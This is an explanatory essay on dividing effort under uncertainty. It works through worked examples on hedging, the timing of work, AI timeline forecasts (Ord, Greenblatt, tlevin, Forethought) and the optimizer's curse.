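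With square-root returns, dividing the budget equally helps 71 people whichever disease arrives, while spending everything on A helps an average of 60. The best division is 69% for A and 31% for B, which helps 83 people if A arrives and 55 if B does, for an average of 72. Diminishing returns therefore give the charity a good reason to prepare for both diseases without trying to remove all the risk.

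An investor has more reason to hedge than a philanthropist, because losing the second half of her savings would hurt her more than losing the first. *Coefficient Giving's Worldview Diversification* argues that philanthropy has no real equivalent of going bankrupt, and that philanthropists should aim for the most expected good and can take larger risks. But philanthropists can still have practical reasons to hedge. Donors may lose heart after discovering that a gift achieved nothing, as EA Forum points out, and a charity with a long run of failures may struggle to raise money.

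Coefficient Giving spreads its own money across areas, partly because returns diminish at its scale, and thinks smaller donors can reasonably focus on one area. But it finds a moral reason most compelling. It doubts that there is a common scale for comparing, say, the suffering of farm animals with human lives. Influence weights can't resolve that doubt, because calculating them requires all the payoffs to be on one scale.

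Some advice to "hedge" amounts to advice to follow influence weights. In *Forethought's Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord recommends hedging against AI transforming the world soon, when people are least prepared, by giving that possibility more effort than its probability alone would justify. If effort does more good when people are unprepared, this raises expected value as well as reducing risk.

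### Work that can wait

How to divide effort also depends on when each scenario might happen. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) gives Ord's example of a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan now, because it couldn't finish earthworks before an early eruption. But it should also start on the earthworks, because otherwise it will have wasted the intervening years if the eruption comes late.

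Suppose the volcano has a 20% chance of erupting this decade and an 80% chance of erupting in the next. The town has 10 units of money to spend in each decade. Returns are logarithmic, the stakes are the same in both scenarios, and preparations for one eruption don't help with the other.

The town has 10 units to spend this decade and will have another 10 next decade, which can only help with the late eruption. Dividing all 20 units by the weights gives 4 to the early eruption and 16 to the late one. Next decade's budget can cover 10 of those 16, so the town should now spend 4 units on the early eruption and 6 on the late one. If it considered only this decade's money, it would follow the weights and spend 2 on the early eruption and 8 on the late one. If it expected to have 40 units next decade, it should spend all of this decade's money on the early eruption, even though that eruption is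 only 20% likely.

This assumes that a unit spent now on the late eruption does as much good as a unit spent next decade. Suppose instead that it does as much as g units spent next decade. If the town spends x on the early eruption, the late one gets the equivalent of 10 + g(10 − x). An extra unit is worth the same in both when

0.2/x = 0.8g/(10 + 10g − gx)

which gives x = 2 + 2/g, up to the limit of 10.

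| Value now of a unit for the late eruption (g) | Spent now on the early eruption | Spent now on the late eruption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 7.8 |

A low g could come from not knowing where to build. If the lava could take either of two valleys and geologists won't know which until next decade, half of any earthworks the town builds now will be in the wrong valley, so g is 0.5. A high g could come from early work that grows, for example if the town trains engineers now who will each train others. If the earthworks take so long to build that next decade's money would come too late to help, the town can't delay any of the work and is back to spending 2 and 8.

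Flexible actions reduce the harm from not knowing which scenario will happen. When g is 0.5 and the town can't save money, its best plan is to spend 6 units on the early eruption and 4 on earthworks, 2 in each valley. If it can save money at no interest, it should spend 4 on the early eruption and keep 6 until the geologists know which valley is at risk. The saved money then does twice as much good as it would have done now. Being able to wait is worth as much to the town as a 16% larger budget in both decades.

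### Ord on the timing of labour

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) considers the same trade-off for risks that could destroy humanity or its long-term prospects. Ord's argument is mostly qualitative. He begins with "nearsightedness", the difficulty of seeing distant problems clearly. Someone who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safer may then learn that another risk was more pressing, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Other things being equal, nearsightedness makes an hour of work more valuable the later it is done.

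Four considerations favour working early. Changing direction does more good before people have gone far the wrong way. Skills and better organisation are useful for longer if people acquire them sooner. Work can produce more work, and Ord thinks an hour spent early on building a movement could well lead to a hundred hours later. Finally, some research has to go through stages in order, and adding people doesn't shorten it much. Ord is least sure about this last point because the business examples he knows of involve a couple of years at most.

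He concludes that people should concentrate on direction, skills and growth over the next decade, and do more of the research on specific risks in later decades. Money, influence and advocates are especially useful to build up early because they can be redirected to whatever turns out to matter. He guesses that nearsightedness could plausibly make specific research worth less than a tenth as much now as later, while work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. If those were values of g in the town's table, the late eruption would get no specific work now, but it would get over three quarters of the budget for work that grows.

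Ord allows that some early research is worthwhile if it shows which risks are credible, attracts academics to the field or keeps a movement going. However, the multipliers are guesses, and the conclusion depends on having time. He took the median answers from a survey of AI experts, 2040 for the whole group and 2050 for the most prominent, and inferred that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. But advice suited to a 30-year wait could do very little good if AI arrives in ten.

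### Cotton-Barratt on early and late scenarios

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared extra safety work for a scenario in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years ("soon") with extra work for one in which it arrives in 20 to 70 years ("later"). Only present-day researchers will have time to work on the "soon" scenario.

His first model assumes that returns are logarithmic and that today's work doesn't affect how much work other people do. An extra unit is then worth less in proportion to r, the total work the scenario will receive before AI arrives. Writing p for a scenario's probability and n for how well people can aim work at it today, the comparison is

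value of soon work ÷ value of later work = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon)

The second model makes the opposite assumption about other people. Work on each scenario grows exponentially from the work already done, so adding 1% today leaves the total 1% higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1% does equal good whenever AI arrives. One unit is a larger percentage of a smaller history, so if h is the work done so far, the comparison becomes

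value of soon work ÷ value of later work = p(soon)/p(later) × h(later)/h(soon)

Cotton-Barratt collected eight estimates of the first ratio in the table from researchers at his institute, and five of each of the others.

| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| How well people can aim work today, soon to later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work before AI arrives, later to soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
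| Work done so far, later to soon | 3 | 1 to 10 |

With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work on the soon scenario is about three times as valuable, even though that scenario is less than a quarter as likely. The second model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later scenario is about one and a half times as valuable. He designed the models to err in opposite directions and thinks the truth is probably between them.

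He concludes that neither scenario is better to work on by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one can beat a typical opportunity in the other. Like Ord, he thinks work for the later scenario is useful mainly for attracting more work. He also thinks the field may be neglecting the soon scenario, partly because few researchers want to spend 20 years on something that will probably look like a waste of time. If AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon, then in most of the other 99% of cases people will look back and think the chance was practically zero.

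The inputs are too uncertain to support much more than this. The first model's answer ranges from 0.12 to 153, depending on whether we take the lowest or the highest estimate of every ratio. Cotton-Barratt also warns that the results depend heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. With square-root returns and the same medians, the first model's answer falls from 3.3 to about 1, because the tenfold difference in total work contributes a factor of only √10. The second model's answer falls from 0.66 to about 0.2, because under square-root returns a 1% increase does more good where the total is larger. The case for favouring the soon scenario would then disappear.

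## Planning around an uncertain date for transformative AI

A person's AI timelines are their beliefs about when AI will reach a stated level of capability or impact. Planning around them is harder than planning around a flood season, because credible dates range from next year to the next century and forecasters are often predicting different events.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Several well-known forecasters brought their dates forward in the autumn of 2026. The largest change came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI to be able to take over AI research during 2027. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports a forecast by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Inc. Russia reports one by his co-founder Shane Legg. The table also includes Toby Ord's forecast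 and the median forecast from LEAP, a panel of experts and forecasters that Lee (2026) describes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI | Probably during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows AI down by much |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
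| Legg, November 2026 | AGI (Inc. Russia gives no definition) | 65% by 2028, up from 50% |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, 80% interval of 3 to 100 years |
| LEAP panel, April to May 2026 | AI that beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a human | Median 2050 |

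The forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones. A company could hand its research over to AI in 2027 without the rest of the world looking very different in 2028. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord compares a new superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate, who would still have to apply for entry-level jobs. He guesses it would need between six months and 20 years to become competent at a senior level, depending on the job. Some forecasts don't specify a milestone. Lee points out that the latest *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, which leaves no clear way to score the prediction.

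The rest of the spread comes from real disagreement about what happens once AI can do AI research. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects such an AI to lead quickly to one that can do everything else. Ord finds this possible but unlikely. Research also involves choosing which problems matter and inventing new approaches, and he doesn't think current systems have shown they can do either. Even if they could, he says, progress might level off.

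The AI Futures Project changed its forecast mainly because of a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance.

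The group's medians had moved before. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward a forecast by the group's Daniel Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028. That forecast was for a milestone before the superhuman researcher, AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. By November, Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had shifted from about 2030 to 2027, so anyone who had planned around 2030 would have had to start again.

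Thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that forecasts of such early dates rely too much on tidy benchmark tasks. He finds that AI inside OpenAI and Google completes much shorter pieces of real work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. But he uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so his findings and METR's could both be right. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters, AI researchers and Todd himself had all underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. This is a good reason to give early dates more weight, though it doesn't show which date is right.

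The AI Futures forecast for 2027 is also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down by much. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 25% chance of a slowdown big enough to prevent it. For most of her own plans, she should use 0.75 × 60% = 45%. If she is deciding whether to campaign for a slowdown, she needs separate forecasts of what would happen with and without one, because the 45% combines the two.

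### Ord's case for broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, Ord argues that most people shouldn't take sides between short and long timelines. Well-informed people still disagree, and anyone who settles on a narrow range of dates has to assume that most of the others are wrong. Individual forecasters are also very unsure. When Ord wrote, even Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, had an 80% interval that ran from 2027 to some time after 2050 for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He considered 2028 the most likely year but gave only a 27% chance of reaching the milestone by then, and his median was 2030.

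Ord divides this distribution by American presidential terms. It gives a 28% chance to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would be planning for the wrong one 65% of the time. The most likely term may not even be the most important. If a given amount of work does more than 1.25 times as much good when AI arrives in the current term, the current term has a larger influence weight than the next one. (Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates, which makes the current term weigh more.)

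Even if transformative AI could arrive anywhere from 3 to 100 years from now, most decisions depend on only a small part of that interval. Ord gives the example of writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. He also thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years. The book would then be too late, so this risk reduces its expected value by about 20%. Whether transformative AI arrives in 2060 or 2120 doesn't affect this calculation.

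After finishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, Ord thought there was no time to write another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. His calculation assumes that a new book would be worthless if transformative AI arrived first and equally useful in every other future. With a 20% chance of AI arriving within five years, the book would only have to be 1.25 times as valuable as the best quick alternative. With a 50% chance, it would have to be twice as valuable, and with an 80% chance, five times.

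He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. His reason is that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. His evidence is mostly from his own career. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, an organisation for people who give away much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. But someone choosing a project today can't know whether it will grow like that, and a fair estimate would have to include the organisations that never grew.

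Ord also describes how different the world could be if AI arrives late. By 2035, the United States will be two presidential terms further on, other companies may lead the field, China may have built its own chip industry, and unemployment caused by AI may have made regulation popular. He concludes that people should put less effort into plans tailored to present-day politicians and companies, and should be less willing to compromise their values to please them. Someone who expects AI in 2028 could reasonably do the opposite, since mostly the same people will probably still be in charge.

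He thinks governments give too little attention to the possibility that transformative AI will arrive early. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have the opposite problem, having gone beyond hedging against early AI and begun to bet on it. He can't be sure, because it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

### A master's degree in four steps

tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, works through a smaller decision than founding an organisation. Someone who wants to work on AI policy can take a job in January 2027, or spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree. The degree would make her 40% more effective in each year from 2029 to 2036 and make no difference after that. Her effectiveness otherwise stays the same.

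The simplest approach uses a median date for transformative AI, say the end of 2033. If she takes the job, she has seven years of work before then. If she does the degree, she has five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness, which is equivalent to the same seven years.

The second step replaces the median with a distribution. With the degree, she loses two years of work if AI arrives at the end of 2028, breaks even if it arrives at the end of 2033, and gains 0.4 × 8 − 2 = 1.2 years if it arrives after 2036. Between 2028 and 2036 her net gain rises linearly with the arrival date, so a wider distribution with the same mean would not change her expected net gain if all of it fell in that range. But the gain stops growing after 2036, and she can lose at most two years.

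tlevin finds that the degree now wins by a small margin. The following constructed distribution gives a similar result: a 20% chance of AI at the end of 2028, 30% at the end of 2032, and 50% after 2036. The degree's average advantage is then −0.4 − 0.12 + 0.6 = +0.08 years. If the first two probabilities are 30% and 20% instead, it becomes −0.08 years and the job wins. A median at the end of 2033 is compatible with either distribution, so the median alone can't settle the choice.

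For the third step, tlevin stops treating the arrival of AI as a deadline. People will make some of the decisions that shape AI's effects before it arrives and others afterwards, such as how to use it, so the timing of the important decisions is what matters. tlevin takes rough figures from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029 to 2032, 20% in 2033 to 2036 and 40% later. The student would miss the first 15 points but gain 40% of the next 45, which is 18, so the degree is better by 3 points.

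The last step multiplies each period's importance by leverage, tlevin's term for how much a person's work can change those decisions. The multipliers are 3 before 2029, 1 from 2029 to 2036, and one third after that. The products are 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, or about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13% of their total. The student would now miss 43.5 points and gain only 17.4, so she should take the job.

| Basis for the choice | Lost by studying in 2027 and 2028 | Gained in 2029 to 2036 | Better option |
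|---|---|---|---|
| Median date | 2 years | 0.4 × 5 = 2 years | Tie |
| Distribution (20%, 30%, 50%) | 2 years | 0.4 × 5.2 = 2.08 years | Degree, barely |
| Importance of decisions | 15 | 0.4 × 45 = 18 | Degree |
| Importance × leverage | 43.5 | 0.4 × 43.5 = 17.4 | Job |

The choice changes as soon as leverage before 2029 exceeds 18 ÷ 15 = 1.2. tlevin uses 3, but says that the multipliers may well be totally wrong. They come from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey by the funder Coefficient Giving in 2024. Since the threshold is so low, though, the true figure could be much less than 3 and the job would still win. (The multiplier of one third has no effect on the choice, because the degree makes no difference after 2036.)

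Other inputs could change the answer just as easily. Without any extra leverage, moving slightly more than 3 points of importance from after 2036 to before 2029 would make the job better, and someone who accepts the November forecasts would probably move more than that. With a leverage of 3, the degree would be better only if it doubled her effectiveness instead of raising it by 40%, or if she could do at least 60% as much good during the degree as in the job, perhaps through a well-placed internship.

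The last step also has a gap, because Greenblatt's percentages describe when people make the decisions, while tlevin's arguments for the multipliers are about when AI arrives. If AI doesn't arrive until 2045, a government may still make an important decision in 2028, and the case for a threefold multiplier only partly applies to that decision. The right multiplier for 2027 and 2028 as a whole is therefore probably lower than the one for futures where AI arrives before 2029.

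tlevin is on leave from a master's degree and doesn't expect to return, but doesn't advise everyone against one. A degree is fairly flexible, because it will still be useful if AI takes longer than expected. Research designed for a late arrival is a riskier investment, since the researcher has to guess what AI, companies and governments will look like by then.

### What a good outcome would be worth

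The degree example measures how much a person can change, but not how much the change would be worth, which may also depend on when AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), a rough research note, compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

Forethought distinguishes two ways of improving the long-run future. One is to make an AI takeover less likely. The benefit, called takeover impact, is the fall in the risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover. The other is to improve the futures without a takeover, for example by preventing a coup that uses AI. The benefit, called trajectory impact, is the rise in value multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. If the chance of avoiding a takeover is 70% and the future without one is worth 40 on a scale of 0 to 100, then cutting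 the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.4, and raising the value by one point is worth 0.7.

To estimate takeover impact, Mia and Will, who wrote the note, each estimated the value of a future without a takeover. They treated this value as the chance of getting close to the best possible future, which they calculated by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having gone well.

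| Chance of | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Mia, 2045 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 | Will, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people not seizing nearly all resources | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| People with good enough values having power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
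| Those values surviving reflection and bargaining with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| All four (recalculated) | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Forethought gives Mia's 2045 result as 0.14, but the four factors multiply to about 0.157. With this correction, Mia's result for 2035 is about 1.75 times her result for 2045, not 1.93 times. The other recalculated results match the printed ones or are very close.

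Mia's values are roughly four to five times as high as Will's, but only the ratios between each person's own values matter when comparing dates. Both consider the future most valuable if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035. They value it at about 1.3 times (Mia) and nearly 1.6 times (Will) what it would be worth if automation came in 2027.

In Mia's estimates, the risk that a very small group seizes power is lowest if automation happens at the middle date, 2035, which is why that date looks best. The risk is then about 20%. If automation happens in 2027, Mia gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country and, if it does, a 22% chance of such a seizure. China has a 10% chance of gaining that advantage and, if it does, a 50% chance of a seizure. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%. If automation happens in 2045, the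 American part of the risk is 2 percentage points instead of 19, because the world has had longer to prepare, but the Chinese part is 25 instead of 5.

These figures are guesses, and the authors call some of them "illegible". They say they could easily have put short timelines first with a slightly different model or on another day. Their agreement is also weak evidence, because they used the same four factors and discussed the arguments with each other. The note is more convincing on the general point that lowering the risk of a takeover is worth more in some futures than in others.

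Forethought draws different advice for different people:

- Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should focus on short timelines if they want to prevent a takeover. They can probably lower the risk by over 1.5 times as much on short timelines, when few people will have had time to join in.
- Funders with the same aim should focus on timelines closer to 2035. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. Later on, there will be more organisations and trained researchers to pay for, and perhaps AI workers that a funder could hire in any number.
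- People trying to improve the long-run future in other ways should focus on timelines of ten years or more, because humanity is then more likely to have avoided a takeover.

Resources also have time to grow. Forethought says that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of this work, has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year. At that rate, it would be two to six times as large after the eight years from 2027 to 2035. But other people will also start working on the problem in that time, which lowers the value of each extra person or dollar.

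### Adding the probabilities

Forethought compares the dates without asking how likely each one is, and says that a large enough difference in likelihood could outweigh the rest. To decide what to work on, a person has to multiply by the probabilities. For work against a takeover, the influence weight of each date is

probability of the date × reduction in takeover risk × value of a future without a takeover

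Suppose a researcher thinks she could lower the risk by 2 units if automation comes around 2027, by 1 unit if it comes around 2035, and by half a unit if it comes around 2045. The units can be as small as she likes. If she has no direct estimate, she could get the proportions from the q(1 − q) rule. She uses Mia's values for the future.

| | Around 2027 | Around 2035 | Around 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
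| Reduction in risk | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reduction × value of the future | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Share of influence weight if the probabilities are 20%, 50% and 30% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| Share of influence weight if the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10% | 74% | 24% | 2% |

She has the most leverage if transformative AI arrives in 2027, but with the first set of probabilities, 2035 gets the most weight. The 2027 scenario gets more weight than the 2035 one once it is about two thirds as likely.

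The same step can reverse Forethought's advice to people working on the long-run future. Suppose humanity has a 60% chance of avoiding a takeover if automation comes in 2027 and an 85% chance if it comes in 2045, and that these people's work would improve the future equally in both cases if humanity avoids a takeover. Leverage is then only 0.85 ÷ 0.60 = 1.4 times as high in 2045. Anyone who thinks 2027 is more than 1.4 times as likely as 2045 should still plan for 2027, unless their work would achieve much more with the extra time. Forethought is unsure whether it would and lists arguments in both directions. Better understanding and more resources would help, but the people now working on AI safety would probably have less influence over whoever was building the AI.

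### Greenblatt and Ord

Greenblatt accepts Ord's main claim that a person's distribution over arrival dates should be wide, but he thinks most people should focus on short timelines anyway. tlevin summarizes his case as two reasons. Scenarios where AI arrives early are more neglected, because if it arrives later, many more people, including world leaders, will have started to work on the problem. Early scenarios are also easier to work on, because we probably already know which companies, countries, techniques and leaders will be involved. Greenblatt adds that work aimed at an early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at a late arrival tends to help less if AI comes early.

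In his interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, and that it addresses the period when society is least prepared. But he doesn't think everyone should choose projects that bring results in the next year or two. He reckons the risk of AI arriving first could cut the expected value of a five-year project by 20%, or even by half, but that this hardly matters if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as a shorter one.

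The two positions fit into one formula. Let p be the chance that AI arrives before a slow project pays off, and assume the project is worthless if it does. A quick project does 1 unit of good if AI arrives late and m units if it arrives early. If the slow project does B units when it is in time, its expected value is (1 − p)B, compared with pm + (1 − p) for the quick one. The slow project is better when

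B > 1 + mp/(1 − p)

| Chance that AI arrives first (p) | Quick work equally useful early and late (m = 1) | Three times as useful early (m = 3) | Ten times as useful early (m = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| 80% | 5 | 13 | 41 |

The table shows how many times as much good the slow project has to do as quick work that pays off in the same late future. With Ord's 20%, tlevin's multiplier of 3 raises the requirement only from 1.25 to 1.75, and a book that is twice as good as the alternative meets that requirement. Someone persuaded by the November forecasts might well believe the chance is 80%, and with the same multiplier the book would then have to be 13 times as good. A project worth 100 times as much meets every requirement in the table.

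Much of the disagreement is therefore about p and B. Greenblatt sees a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031. Ord gives about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, but that is a later milestone, so their beliefs probably differ less than these numbers suggest. They also have different projects in mind. A 40% improvement from a degree barely passes the easiest test in the table and fails the rest, while founding a successful research field could pass nearly all of them. But the figures of 10 and 100 are Ord's suppositions about what such projects achieve, and few people have an option that good.

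Greenblatt's point about work staying useful matters less when an early arrival is likely. The table assumes that quick work keeps its full value of 1 unit in late futures. If it kept none, every number in the table would fall by 1. That would be a big change at the top left, where the requirement would drop from 1.25 to 0.25, but a negligible one at the bottom right.

Greenblatt and Ord may also differ on which work matters most. The objection Greenblatt finds most persuasive is that a large share of effort should go to improving futures without a takeover, and that such work has more leverage when AI arrives late. He currently rejects both claims but is unsure about them. Ord's examples of worthwhile slow projects include international treaties and institutions for a world with little work left for people to do, which would be useful mainly in futures where humanity keeps control.

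Ord proposes that people specialise. Governments and the AI safety community should make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible date, but no individual has to prepare for all of them. People who are well placed to achieve something now should carry on, and people with a rare chance to build an institution or rise to a senior position over ten years shouldn't give it up just because AI might come first. He thinks some people avoid such long projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete, but that outcome wouldn't show that they had chosen badly.

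Under Thezvi's stricter test, a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it has no fallback for a later arrival. This is sensible for a government, which can prepare an evacuation plan as well as earthworks. But the test would rule out both Ord's book and an all-out two-year effort on existing AI systems if applied to one person's career, though a community might do best with some people on each.

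A newcomer to the field who specialises still has to choose which arrival date to prepare for. Because returns diminish, the best choice depends on how many people are already preparing for each date. Ord suspects that the field has too few people on slow projects. tlevin isn't sure that the field's current division of effort is far from the 44%, 24%, 19% and 13% of the degree example. Neither gives a count. A survey of what people in the field are working on, and which arrival dates that work would suit, could settle more of this disagreement than another forecast would.

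## Checking a result that rests on small probabilities or guessed stakes

Several of the comparisons so far depend on guesses, such as tlevin's threefold multiplier or Ord's suggestion that a slow project might do 10 times as much good as a quick one. Three checks show how far to trust a result like that:

1. Find the value of each guess at which the decision would change.
2. If an option stood out from many others, lower its estimate, because luck probably helped it to stand out.
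3. Work out how much of the total comes from very unlikely outcomes.

### Break-even values

The break-even value of a guess is the value at which two actions come out equally good, with everything else held fixed. The flood town's break-even probability for a severe season is 4%, and tlevin's degree breaks even with the job when leverage before 2029 is 1.2. The chooser only has to know whether the true value is above or below break-even, which is often much easier than knowing the true value itself.

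For the resident deciding whether to vote for the mayor, a vote is worth $5 million in a tie and nothing otherwise. If voting takes an hour that she values at $10, she should vote as long as the chance of a tie is above 1 in 500,000. Every forecast that allowed at least half a point of uncertainty about the mayor's support gave a chance of 1 in 250,000 or higher, and even Barnett's lower limit was 1 in 320,000, so she can vote without settling which forecast is right. If she valued the hour at $50, the break-even chance would be 1 in 100,000. She should then vote if her uncertainty is 2 points (1 in 57,000) but not if it is 10 points (1 in 250,000), so a better forecast would help her decide.

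Changing one guess at a time can make a result look safer than it is. Suppose the council thinks the chance of a severe season might be 5% rather than 10%, and the barrier's value might be 25 rather than 50. Either change alone lowers the barrier's expected value to 2.5, still ahead of the roads at 2, but both together lower it to 1.25. When a result depends on the product of two guesses, the council should look for the break-even value of that product, which here is 2.

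This check is least helpful for very small probabilities. If an action breaks even at a probability of 1 in 10 billion, there may be no evidence to show whether the real probability is higher or lower.

### The optimizer's curse

A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten closed boxes of gold coins, each with an estimate on the lid. The estimate for the first box is 50, which is exactly right. The commenter made each of the other nine estimates by taking the true number, adding one random number of up to 20 and subtracting another, which gave 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box marked 60 looks best, but all nine of these boxes contain 45 coins, fewer than the first. None of the estimates was biased, but picking the highest meant picking the one with the largest upward error.

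*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. Anyone who chooses the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average. If three options are equally good, the one that looks best will fall short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With 30 options, the average shortfall is about two standard deviations.

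Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but by less than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) changes the average shortfall from 0.22 to 0.54 when three options are one standard deviation apart. The chooser still picks the best option 73% of the time.

In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Gelman stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, and that the choice itself may still be good. He and two colleagues found the same bias in plans that leave some decisions for later. An analyst who assumes that people will take the option that looks better at each later decision will overestimate the value of the whole plan.

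The choice can go wrong, though, if some estimates are much less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 projects by lives saved per million dollars. The true values had a standard deviation of 100. Half the estimates had errors with a standard deviation of 50, and the other half, for "speculative" projects, had errors four times as large. The speculative projects were no better on average, but one of them had the highest estimate 93% of the time. Picking the reliable project with the highest estimate instead saved nearly twice as many lives.

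Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the chooser would have expected before doing the analysis. If both the true values and the errors follow normal curves, the corrected estimate is

αV + (1 − α)μ, where α = σ_μ² / (σ_μ² + σ_V²)

Here V is the estimate, μ is the prior mean, σ_μ² is the variance of the true values and σ_V² is the variance of the errors. Suppose a foundation expects a typical project to do 1 unit of good per dollar and estimates that a new project does 10. If the two variances are equal, α is one half and the corrected estimate is 5.5. The corrected estimate is 8.2 if the errors have half the standard deviation of the true values, and 2.8 if they have twice the standard deviation. A well-tested project worth 4 would rank below the new one in the first two cases and above it in the third.

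(Guesses about stakes are often wrong by a factor instead of an amount. It then makes more sense to apply the formula to logarithms. If 1 and 10 are medians and the variances of the logarithms are equal, the corrected median is √10, or about 3.2.)

With this correction, titotal's evaluator chose a reliable project 90% of the time and saved more lives than with any of the simpler rules. But titotal had made up both variances and so knew them. A real evaluator sees only estimates, which mix true differences with errors. Similar projects may also share the same mistakes, which weakens the curse, so a formula that treats the errors as independent will correct too much. GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse and relies partly on close scrutiny of its top candidates. But it multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming, which rests largely on one experiment, by 0.13. Applying the formula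 on top of that would correct for some of the same error twice.

Influence weights are especially prone to the curse because each is the product of two guesses. If a researcher compares 30 combinations of scenario and project, the combination with the largest weight will probably be one where she has overestimated the probability, the influence or both. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* applies similar reasoning to rankings of threats to humanity. Its results come from a toy model with assumed inputs, so they are better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size.

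### How much comes from the tail

*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) describes a simple way to see how much the tail of a distribution, the part containing its most extreme outcomes, matters. In its example, officials are deciding how far from a fault line people may build. They first ignore any earthquake with less than a 1% chance per year and get a distance of 100 metres. Then they repeat the analysis with cutoffs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the answer stays near 100 metres, the rarer earthquakes don't matter. If it rises for a while and settles, the tail matters but the analysis still works. If it goes from 200 to 400 to 1,000 metres and keeps rising, there is no best distance.

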